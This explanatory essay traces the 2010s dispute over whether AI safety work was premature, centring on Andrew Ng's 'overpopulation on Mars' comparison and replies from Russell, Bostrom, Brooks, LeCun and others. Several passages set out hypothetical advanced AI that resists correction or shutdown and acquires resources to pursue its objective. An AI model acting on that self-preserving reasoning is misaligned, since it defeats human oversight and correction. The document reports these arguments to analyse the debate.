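# The view that AI safety was premature, and the "overpopulation on Mars" analogy

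## Before 2015: the warning about advanced AI and the field that heard it

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. In the 2010s, a small but growing group of philosophers and computer scientists called for work on the harm that machines more capable than people might one day cause. Many leading AI researchers answered that such work was premature because the danger was too far off, or nobody could yet do anything useful about it, or both. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2015, when he compared worrying about such machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

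In this dispute, human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Neither existed when the argument began, and the two sides disagreed about how much that mattered.

### The warning

The warning has four steps. Machines may exceed people at planning and invention, as they already do at chess. Such a machine would pursue whatever objective its makers gave it. People find it very hard to write down everything they care about, so the objective would probably leave something out. And a capable machine would have reason to resist correction, because it could not achieve its current objective if someone switched it off or gave it a new one. The worst case would be human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers on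 the subject call such a danger an existential risk.

None of this requires malice or consciousness. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made this point in a short 2014 statement, reproduced by AI Impacts in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. Russell expects trouble from an incomplete objective because of elementary optimization. Suppose an outcome depends on *n* variables and the objective includes only *k* of them. The optimizer will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values, since it loses nothing by doing so. If a machine divides 100 hectares between factories and farmland and is scored only on factory output, it will use all 100 for factories. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

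Even instructions that sound harmless could be dangerous. In his lecture slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell used "calculate pi" and "cure cancer" as examples. Whatever its goal, a machine is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the goal unchanged, and gets more computers and money.

That last step applies only to a machine that makes and carries out its own plans, which no AI system of the time did to any great extent. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit devoted to the problem, conceded this in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), where he contrasted future planners with "today's simple AI systems". So the argument was about machines that nobody could yet inspect, and much of the later dispute over timing stems from this.

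The warning about advanced AI is nearly as old as the computer. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, list Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who pointed to the risks, and say that Wiener stated the problem clearly in 1960. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it were docile enough to tell people how to control it.

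In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) quotes that passage and finds it astonishing how little attention the founders of AI gave the subject. They thought human-level machines were close, but for the most part they did not ask what would come after or whether their project carried any risk.

### The AI winters

The optimism of AI's founders hurt later researchers. Ten scientists met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, after telling their funder that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. Over the next two decades, researchers wrote programs that proved theorems, solved calculus problems and moved simulated blocks on command. The programs worked on small problems but failed on larger ones. Bostrom illustrates why with a theorem prover that has five axioms and one rule of inference. To find a five-line proof by trying every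 combination, it must check 5⁵, or 3,125, of them. For a fifty-line proof, it must check 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴, which is too many for any computer.

By the mid-1970s, disappointment had set in, funding had fallen and AI had gone out of fashion. In Bostrom's account, this was the first "AI winter". Funding returned in the early 1980s, when Japan launched its Fifth-Generation Computer Systems Project and other governments followed. Companies built hundreds of expert systems, which drew simple inferences from facts supplied by specialists and coded by hand by programmers. Small systems were of little use, and large ones cost too much to keep up to date. After a second collapse in the late 1980s, private investors avoided anything sold as artificial intelligence, and even academics came to dislike the name.

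Not all historians accept this chronology. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Thomas Haigh (2023) argues that the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s despite its failures. In a follow-up column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, he places the real winter in the late 1980s, after a bubble of government money and hype. Either way, a senior researcher in 2010 could remember at least one crash that followed promises of thinking machines.

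This memory probably shaped how the field received warnings about AI. A warning about superintelligence assumes that AI research will succeed beyond anything it has achieved so far, and to people who had watched such predictions ruin their colleagues, it sounded like the old hype recast as a threat. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) blamed overpromising for a cycle of "reduced funding and startups crashing and careers destroyed", and attributed the alarm of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to the same mythology that produced the promises. Some of this distrust was justified. Bostrom observes that the expected date of human-level AI had stayed about twenty years away since the 1940s. But he adds that these premature predictions do not show that human-level AI will never arrive, only that the difficulties were greater than the pioneers foresaw.

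Fear, rather than disappointment, could also have caused the next AI winter. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo setting out topics for a long-running Stanford study, Horvitz (2014) asked whether anxiety about loss of control "that some consider premature or erroneous" might slow or stop research that would otherwise help people.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, the memo's author and a researcher at Microsoft, had asked AI researchers to consider the question once before. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, Horvitz convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. After months of discussion by email and phone, most of them, including Ng, met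 in February 2009 at Asilomar in California.

The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes three working groups. One discussed the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, another shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and the third ethics and law. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" (a popular name for the moment when machines surpass people), and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

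The panelists still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could establish how likely one was. They also advised investing in defenses against criminal misuse of AI, although they knew of no case in which anyone had used AI methods for malicious ends. So the panel had no general objection to early preparation, but it thought an intelligence explosion improbable.

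The choice of Asilomar recalled a 1975 meeting at which molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman were careful to limit the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium, when their technique was new and advancing quickly, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

At least one panelist, David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, disagreed. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, he would not commit to a date but said that computers might out-think humans within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. The New York Times (2009) gave the public a more alarming picture than the panel's report did, under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*.

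### What deep learning could and could not do

In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled the mood of 2009 as "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside the field, and the panelists had found them alarmist. Five years later, Selman reported that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machines had begun to see and hear.

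They did so by deep learning, which trains neural networks. These are layers of simple computing units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the network gives the right answers. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power than was available then, and many researchers had given up on the approach in the meantime. In 2012 a deep network won the main annual contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and speech recognition improved too. Selman thought the consequences would spread, because decades of work on planning and reasoning had assumed that somebody would give the machine a description of its surroundings. Stanford's 2005 robot car, Stanley, had driven around "blind", according to Selman.

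AI still lacked common sense and a full understanding of language. Selman illustrated this with a sentence borrowed from Etzioni, "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." Any adult knows that "it" refers to the table, but a program of 2014 had no dependable way to work this out because the grammar also allows "it" to mean the ball. Bostrom reported that many researchers thought fully understanding language was about as hard as building a human-level machine, so that anyone who solved one problem would have solved the other or come very close.

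Both camps could draw on this record. A skeptic could cite the Styrofoam as evidence that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. Someone inclined to worry could reply that the field had just failed to foresee its largest advance in decades, and so was a poor judge of what was in sight. One of Bostrom's own forecasts proved too slow. In *Superintelligence*, he extrapolated from the progress of Go programs and suggested that they might beat the human champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016.

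### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Until 2014, the writing on the long-term risk consisted of conference papers, edited volumes and a few books by journalists. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) judged Bostrom's 2014 book clearer and more rigorous than any of them. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book.

The book divided the old warning into two theses that people could criticize separately. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. If both are true, intelligence alone will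 not make a machine benign, and a machine with a carelessly chosen goal may come into conflict with people over things both need. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, except that humans get to make the first move.

Bostrom also tried to say how fast the change might come. The book treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

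rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Past a crossover point, the system itself supplies most of this effort, so the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, and if it rises faster than that, growth slows.

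Nobody knew which case held, and Brundage collected the doubts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might block progress in AI. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills that can't all be improved in one place, so he could not see how one project would race ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding reliably speeds up a technology. Brundage was persuaded that the topic deserved serious research, but he noted that none of Bostrom's better proposals for controlling a superintelligence was detailed enough to implement soon. A critic who thought it was too early for useful work could have cited that remark.

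Dafoe and Russell quote the disclaimer in Bostrom's book that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict its date precisely. Bostrom also thought that the researchers in his own opinion survey had put too little probability on late dates. Muehlhauser, too, expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but he saw a reason to start work anyway, because making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. Russell made the same case in his slides with a joke in which an alien civilization emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receives an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

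The case for starting early therefore rested on lead time, the time it takes to prepare for a problem, and a distant arrival date alone did not refute it. But the estimate of several decades was a guess, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that it could be wrong. The technical problems might look less daunting after a few decades of ordinary AI research, or the world might cooperate when the risk was closer, as it had over the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

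### The open letter of January 2015

In the first days of 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists. The organizers kept the press out so that people could speak freely, according to the institute's *AI conference* (2015). An open letter followed on January 11.

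The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. The signatories recommended more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They called this research "important and timely" and said there were concrete directions to pursue immediately. They did not propose a pause or regulation, or mention superintelligence or extinction.

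The letter's mildness helps explain who signed it, since a researcher could sign while believing that superintelligence was twenty years away, two hundred years away, or impossible. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from a Cambridge research center on existential risk, reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed at the release, and thousands of people added their names later. Bostrom and Muehlhauser signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone. So did Horvitz and Selman, six years after reporting their panel's skepticism. The list also came to include the three founders of DeepMind, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio, and Etzioni, who would complain the following year about news coverage of the long-term risks. In slides from about this time, Selman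 wrote that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, with "no consensus on what should be done about this".

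## 2015 to 2017: what Andrew Ng said about Mars

The earliest known version of Andrew Ng's Mars comparison dates from late February 2015, about six weeks after the open letter. Ng repeated it for two years with different wording. The differences matter because he forecast when dangerous AI might arrive in some versions and avoided any forecast in others.

### Who Ng was and what prompted the remark

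Ng had sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and had since become one of the best-known people in deep learning. According to the San Jose Mercury News profile *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu* (2016), he joined the Stanford faculty in 2002, founded the deep-learning project Google Brain in 2011, and co-founded the online-course company Coursera with Daphne Koller in 2012. He became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in May 2014.

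Reporters asked Ng about the dangers of AI because famous people outside the field had begun to warn of them. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) traces the warnings to the influence of Bostrom's book. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". Bill Gates expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well. He expected that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern.

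Ng had made most of his argument before he mentioned Mars to a reporter. *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015), an interview published on February 2, 2015, ended with an emailed question about whether AI was a potential threat. Ng replied that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown, because software could become more intelligent without becoming sentient. He thought the larger problem was work, since self-driving cars might affect the jobs of 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States. He called talk of killer robots "an unnecessary distraction" from that problem.

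Ng made the Mars comparison later the same month, in an interview with the news site Fusion that is now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. The robotics site Robohub linked to it on February 27, in a post with the same title (2015). When the interviewer raised the warnings of Musk and Stephen Hawking, Ng answered as one of "those of us shipping AI technology". He said he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues wrote to software that would "turn evil". He said he did not work on preventing that for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

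Ng went on to say that in hundreds of years, when people have settled Mars, overpopulation there might be a serious problem, with people dying of pollution. He imagined someone asking how he could not care about them, and answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

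### How the wording changed

In March 2015 Ng gave a keynote at the chipmaker Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference in San Jose. He planned to "separate hype from reality", according to the advance description in JetsonHacks' *GTC 2015 Keynotes* (2015), now that people were linking deep learning to everything from world peace to evil killer robots. Two days before Ng spoke, Nvidia's chief executive had questioned Musk on the same stage about Musk's earlier remark that AI research was "summoning the demon". According to BabelTechReviews' *Nvidia's GTC 2015 Wrap-Up* (2015), Musk pointed out that he had said "potentially" and called self-driving cars a narrow form of AI. In his keynote, Ng said that any danger from self-aware AI was too far in the future to be a concern.

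People usually trace the best-known version of the Mars remark to this keynote. In it, Ng grants that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future", but says he does not work on the problem today for the same reason he does not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, dates the words to 2015 but does not say where Ng spoke them, and the BabelTechReviews reporter does not mention Mars. The Fusion interview is therefore a more reliable source for what Ng first said.

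By early May, Ng was giving a different reason not to worry about evil AI. In a second interview with Garling, *Andrew Ng: Why 'Deep Learning' Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines* (2015), he still said that a computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now if people invented "a technology that we haven't heard of yet", but that he did not know what would happen in five years. He asked how people could worry productively about overpopulation on Mars when they had "never set foot on the planet". That September he guessed that fear of superintelligence had already peaked, but said he might be wrong.

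In early 2016 Ng wrote the comparison down himself, in a Quora answer about whether AI was an existential threat to humanity. HuffPost republished the answer as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. Ng now referred to "AI evil superintelligence" instead of AI turning evil, and he no longer mentioned centuries. The reason he gave was "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He also criticized other people's work more strongly than before, writing that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

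Ng gave the shortest version on March 9, 2016, at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He did not object to people setting up committees to study the matter, but he did not want to sit on one.

Ng gave his fullest account in *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, a talk at Stanford's business school in early 2017. He now said that worrying about "evil AI killer robots" was only "a little bit like" worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He called the timing of breakthroughs very hard to predict, and said the breakthrough that made AI sentient might come in decades, hundreds of years or thousands of years. The university's summary, by Lynch (2017), leaves out the possibility of decades. Lynch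 also states flatly that AI will not someday control the human race, a stronger claim than Ng made in the talk.

Ng first used the remark to explain why he did not work on the problem, and later to judge anyone who worried about it. He also changed his support for it. He began with a forecast, "hundreds of years", which could turn out to be wrong. He later said "we haven't landed", which describes how early a stage the field is at and is consistent with his admission in 2017 that the next stage might be only decades away.

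### Ng's technical reasons

Ng also gave evidence about AI, which the Mars analogy does not contain. The Fusion interviewer asked whether forty more years of faster computers would produce sentient AI. Without answering yes or no, Ng said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". His example was machine translation. English-to-Chinese translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that existed in both languages, more than a person could read in a lifetime. They still translated far worse than people who had seen a small fraction of it.

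The program was trained on more text than a person reads, but it translated worse. If both learned in the same way, it should have translated better. Ng concluded that "the human's learning algorithm is very different", and nobody knew what that algorithm was.

That September, Ng gave a more general version of the argument to Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*. Almost all the money that AI earned came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from many examples of inputs paired with correct outputs, then predicts the output for a new input. It might learn to tell whether an email is spam, or to transcribe a recording. Ng called this "such a narrow form of learning" and gave it as one reason why the talk of superintelligence was overblown. People also learn by observing the world without being given the answers, which researchers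 call unsupervised learning, and computers had only rudimentary ways of doing that.

Ng gave everyday examples of AI's failures. A caller might say, "Please call Carol at 555-1000 … no, wait, 1005", and he doubted that a computer would dial the right number. In March 2016 he told the San Jose Mercury News that deep learning could not hold a meaningful conversation. He said a carefully chosen demonstration might look like one, but anyone who tried the system would soon see it go "off the rails".

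At Stanford, Ng tried to dispel fear by explaining what a neural network is. He drew a straight line through a graph of house prices against floor area. That line is a network with one unit, which takes in a size and gives out a price. A larger network combines many such units. One might use the size and the number of bedrooms to estimate how large a family the house suits, another might use the zip code and the wealth of the neighborhood to estimate the quality of the local schools, and a last unit would combine these into a price. With enough examples, the network learns which intermediate quantities matter without anyone specifying them. Ng said that students who learned the mathematics often seemed slightly disappointed that it was so simple. He thought the usual comparison with the brain had misled the public, because scientists had almost no idea how the brain works.

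He also gave the audience a rule of thumb he used with product managers at Baidu. If a typical person can do a task with at most one second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. He admitted the rule had exceptions in both directions. Progress on a task tended to slow once a program passed human performance, because only until then could people supply the correct answers and explain the program's mistakes. A program that learned by imitating people would therefore not easily become much better than them.

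This was good evidence that the systems of 2015 were far from human-level AI, but weaker evidence about how long the gap would last. The translation programs needed much more data than people do, but an inefficient method can still reach a high level with enough data and computing power. Ng himself thought that data and computing power drove much of the progress in machine learning, an opinion he described as unpopular among academics. He compared AI to a rocket, with large computers as the engine and data as the fuel, and said that engineers were now building much bigger engines. The translation programs had used up the text that existed in two languages, but in the Quora answer Ng pointed out that unsupervised learning could use far more data, because nobody had to label it.

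AlphaGo was also an exception to the argument from imitation at the time. Higginbotham, reporting on the Structure Data talk, mentions that AlphaGo had won at Go the night before and credits kinds of learning beyond supervised learning. AlphaGo had improved partly by playing against itself, so it did not depend on people to show it every good move.

Ng wrote on Quora that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough in such methods, but that "none of us can predict when there will be one".

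### The argument behind the image

Put together from all the versions, Ng's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could threaten humanity only after a breakthrough to which current methods show no clear path.
2. Nobody can predict when that breakthrough will come, and it may be hundreds of years away.
3. Until people know more about what such AI would be like, they cannot work productively on its dangers.
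4. AI will soon cost many people their jobs, and governments and companies can do something about that now.
5. Attention and money that go to the remote danger do not go to the near one.

Conclusion: apart from a handful of researchers, people should leave the remote danger for later and turn to job losses.

At Stanford, Ng said that research on "anti evil AI" was a positive thing and that perhaps ten people in the United States could do it, just as ten people could form a committee on Mars and write some papers. He complained about "a massive misallocation of resources" but gave no figure for what anyone was spending.

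The Mars analogy supports the third premise. Some problems would be terrible if they arose but are still not worth anyone's time today. A planner who wanted to prevent overcrowding on Mars would need to know how the settlers lived, how many there were and what they breathed, and nobody can find out yet. High stakes alone therefore do not oblige people to start work now. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues only from the size of the catastrophe, as Ng's imaginary critic does when pleading for the Martian poor.

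But the analogy cannot show that AI is a problem of this kind. To show that, Ng would have had to examine the research people were proposing and explain why it would fail. The January open letter had said that there were concrete research directions to pursue immediately, but he did not discuss them in any of these statements. Some people who took the danger seriously still thought Ng had a point. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), a discussion of the Fusion interview on the forum LessWrong, one participant wrote that not knowing how to work on the problem productively "seems accurate" even for someone who had looked into it.

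The Mars analogy suggests that dangerous AI is remote but doesn't argue for it. Everybody agrees that an overcrowded Mars is far off, so a listener who accepts the comparison has already accepted that dangerous AI is far off too. Ng's actual reasons for thinking so were the translation programs and the limits of supervised learning. His admission that nobody could say when the breakthrough would come also weakens the claim. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion stated the opposing position, that people who cannot tell how much time they have should not be confident that they have enough.

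The Mars analogy fits even less well with the claim that no path leads from current methods to dangerous AI. Engineers broadly know how to send people to Mars and mainly lack the money and machinery. If AI were in that position, we would know the path to dangerous AI and be unsure only how far away it was. Stuart Russell and others later used the analogy to argue against Ng.

The Mars analogy has no bearing on job losses, the part of the argument that Ng pressed hardest. In the Fusion interview he expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farmhands. At Structure Data he predicted losses within a couple of years and proposed a basic income or, if Americans would not accept that, payments to people who studied. By 2017 he was saying that the "evil AI hype" whitewashed the issue. He said he knew leaders in machine learning whose projects would eliminate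 particular jobs, and that the people who held those jobs had no idea. He argued that Silicon Valley should own up to the problems it caused.

Even if all of this is true, the remote danger could still deserve work. That work would compete with efforts to address job losses only if the same people or money would otherwise go to those efforts, and Ng did not show that they would. A computer scientist who stopped studying how to specify a machine's objective would not necessarily turn to retraining truck drivers. Ng's worry about distraction was more plausible for politicians and newspapers, whose attention is limited.

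At Stanford, Ng also said that frightening stories led wealthy people and governments to fund research on evil AI, that this research produced more frightening stories, and that a small group had "a clear financial incentive" to keep this going. Ng himself had an incentive to play down the danger, as chief scientist of a company that made its money from AI, but neither incentive is evidence of whether the danger is real.

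### Sentience and evil

Ng nearly always described the danger as a machine becoming conscious or malicious. The danger Russell and Bostrom warned about requires neither consciousness nor malice, as Russell's example of the factories and the farmland shows. Saying that software is growing more intelligent but not more sentient is therefore not reassuring, because their warning is about intelligence.

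One LessWrong reader called this "the critical mistake" and wrote that if AIs could turn evil, the problem of making them friendly would be half solved. The reader seems to have meant that a machine that could turn against good must already have some idea of what good is, and nobody knew how to give a machine that. Another reader tried to separate three questions that were getting mixed up: whether intelligence brings good goals with it, whether human-level AI is near, and whether the danger looks like a Hollywood film. Ng had rejected the Hollywood scenario and the claim that human-level AI was near, but he had said little about whether intelligence brings good goals, which was the real point of disagreement.

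Others used such terms too. Musk had talked about demons, and the Fusion interviewer's question about the next forty years was about sentient AI. The term "killer robots" caused further confusion because it is also the popular name for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) reports that 116 technology leaders had asked the United Nations to ban such weapons, then quotes Ng as someone less concerned. In its version of the Mars line, Ng says "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". An autonomous weapon requires neither superintelligence nor a distant breakthrough, so the line is a much weaker reply to the letter's signatories than to Bostrom.

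Yet Ng's mistake about sentience does not refute the rest of his case. His evidence from translation was about what machines could do, so it did not depend on his remarks about evil. After leaving Baidu, he made the point without mentioning evil. *AI expert: Worry more about jobs than killer robots* reports that he said at a *Harvard Business Review* event that he did not see "a clear path for AI to surpass human-level intelligence". That claim addresses the warning directly, because the machine that Good, Russell and Bostrom had described would surpass people.

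## 2013 to 2017: other researchers who thought the worry too early

Others besides Ng called the worry about superintelligence premature, but they did not all mean the same thing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the danger was centuries away. Yann LeCun and Eric Horvitz thought it remote but wanted some people to prepare for it. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, distrusted the argument itself. Others objected mainly that the worry drew attention away from harm computers were already causing.

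### Rodney Brooks: centuries away

Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years" in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an essay published on Robohub in November 2014, three months before Ng's Mars remark. He thought people had mistaken a real advance in one part of AI for progress toward a machine that has intentions and understands the world.

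Brooks argued that deep learning, which could tell whether a picture showed a cat, did little to help a machine know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He said it also did not help a machine explain its answer, work out what would follow if the answer were wrong, or want anything. He thought a machine would need all these abilities, and a deep understanding of people, before it could set out to harm them.

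Brooks built robots, so he knew how far they were from this. He thought the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his previous company, perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot in the world. It finds its way around moved furniture, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer pick up the sound of dirt. But unlike a sheep, which treats humans as a special kind of thing, it has no concept of people and treats them as obstacles.

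Brooks did not expect faster computers to close the gap. People had been building winged aircraft for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, as birds do constantly. They did it by working out the mathematics of stalling wings. Brooks thought that understanding the world and outwitting people would each require much harder innovations. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, thirty years of work might produce AI with the intentions of a lizard.

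Brooks's forecast that human-level AI is centuries away is the weak part of his case. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and people tended to pick a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing, which is as good a reason to distrust his own forecast as to distrust a promise of human-level AI by 2035. In the same essay, he called the time scale "a completely open question".

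Brooks was also writing about malevolent machines, which Russell and Bostrom were not warning about. He later made an objection that does apply to their warning, saying that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems but would have no reason to avoid them if its objective did not take them into account.

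### LeCun and Horvitz: remote, but worth some precautions

LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, called reporters' questions about the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". He had been complaining about hype since at least 2013, when he wrote that it had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Scott Alexander quoted both remarks in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, along with a longer answer in which LeCun sounds much less dismissive. Even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away, LeCun said, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". His model was the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began before genetic engineering was widely used. He agreed with Yoshua Bengio that there was "quite a bit of time".

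LeCun also held a view that did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive. Russell quotes him as saying that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation, and no jealousy, "unless we build these emotions into them". If so, designers can leave them out, and there is little to prepare for. Russell answered that a machine needs no instinct for self-preservation, because any objective gives it a reason to stay switched on.

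Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, similarly complained that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer will create its own goals. The technology writer Ramez Naam quoted him in a 2015 Marginal Revolution post, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* Alexander thought this showed that people had not read Bostrom, whose whole concern was that the machine would keep the goals it was given.

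The press often presented Horvitz as a voice of calm, under headlines such as *Nothing To Fear From Artificial Intelligence, Says Microsoft's Eric Horvitz*. In an NPR interview, which Alexander also quotes, he doubted that a virtual receptionist like the one he was building could lead to something that takes over the world. The interviewer reported that he compared this to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. But Horvitz would not call the singularity ridiculous, and he and other scientists had been asking how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself. He said the stakes were high enough that even with a small chance of such scenarios, "it's worth investing time and effort to be proactive".

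This is how people think about insurance. A homeowner can insure a house without expecting it to burn down, and Horvitz could similarly doubt the takeover and still want the work done. But this reasoning does not determine how much to spend, and, as Cegłowski emphasized, it becomes suspect when the imagined loss is so large that any probability at all seems to justify the premium.

### Maciej Cegłowski: an argument that misleads clever people

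Cegłowski gave his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) at a web developers' conference in Zagreb. He first set out the premises of the argument for an intelligence explosion: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, minds much more capable than ours are possible, computers can still get much faster, and an artificial mind would work at electronic speed and want to improve itself.

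Cegłowski then attacked the argument in two ways, which he called the inside view and the outside view. The inside view meant weighing the argument on its merits. He pointed out that AI was succeeding because engineers poured huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks. Nobody could easily see how a trained network worked, and it had no part it could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. It could improve only by training on more data. He compared such a network to a neurosurgeon who cannot find the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it. He also thought a young machine would have to learn from people, and so could learn only at human speed.

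These are reasons to doubt that a machine could go from human level to superintelligence over a weekend, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that it could get there slowly. He also doubted that programmers, who can't even build a secure webcam, could write a permanent moral code into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. If he was right, people who expect such a machine have more reason to worry.

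Taking the outside view means judging an argument by who is making it instead of on its merits. Suppose visitors in robes and beads spend an hour persuading you that a UFO is coming. You may be unable to find the flaw, but you know enough about people to recognize a cult. Cegłowski thought AI risk looked much the same, with a godlike being, a promise of immortality, great urgency and a need for money. Its believers multiplied enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. Bostrom had pictured the happiness of future minds as tears of joy that could refill Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski said that by this reasoning, it was no longer rational to work on malaria, war or global warming.

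This is sensible advice for someone who can't check an argument and knows they are easily persuaded. But it is weak evidence about machines, because strange people sometimes gather around true ideas. The talk itself opens with a case where the outside view would have failed. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether an atomic test would set the atmosphere on fire, which Cegłowski calls "a legitimate concern". Someone who judged ideas by how outlandish they sounded would have told them not to bother checking, but they did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead with the test.

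Cegłowski replied that the physicists understood nuclear reactions, but nobody understood minds. He compared the science of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. The alchemists experimented carefully and were right that matter consists of tiny particles, but they couldn't weigh gases precisely enough to make the discoveries they needed. Physicists eventually learned to turn other metals into gold, though the gold they produce is radioactive.

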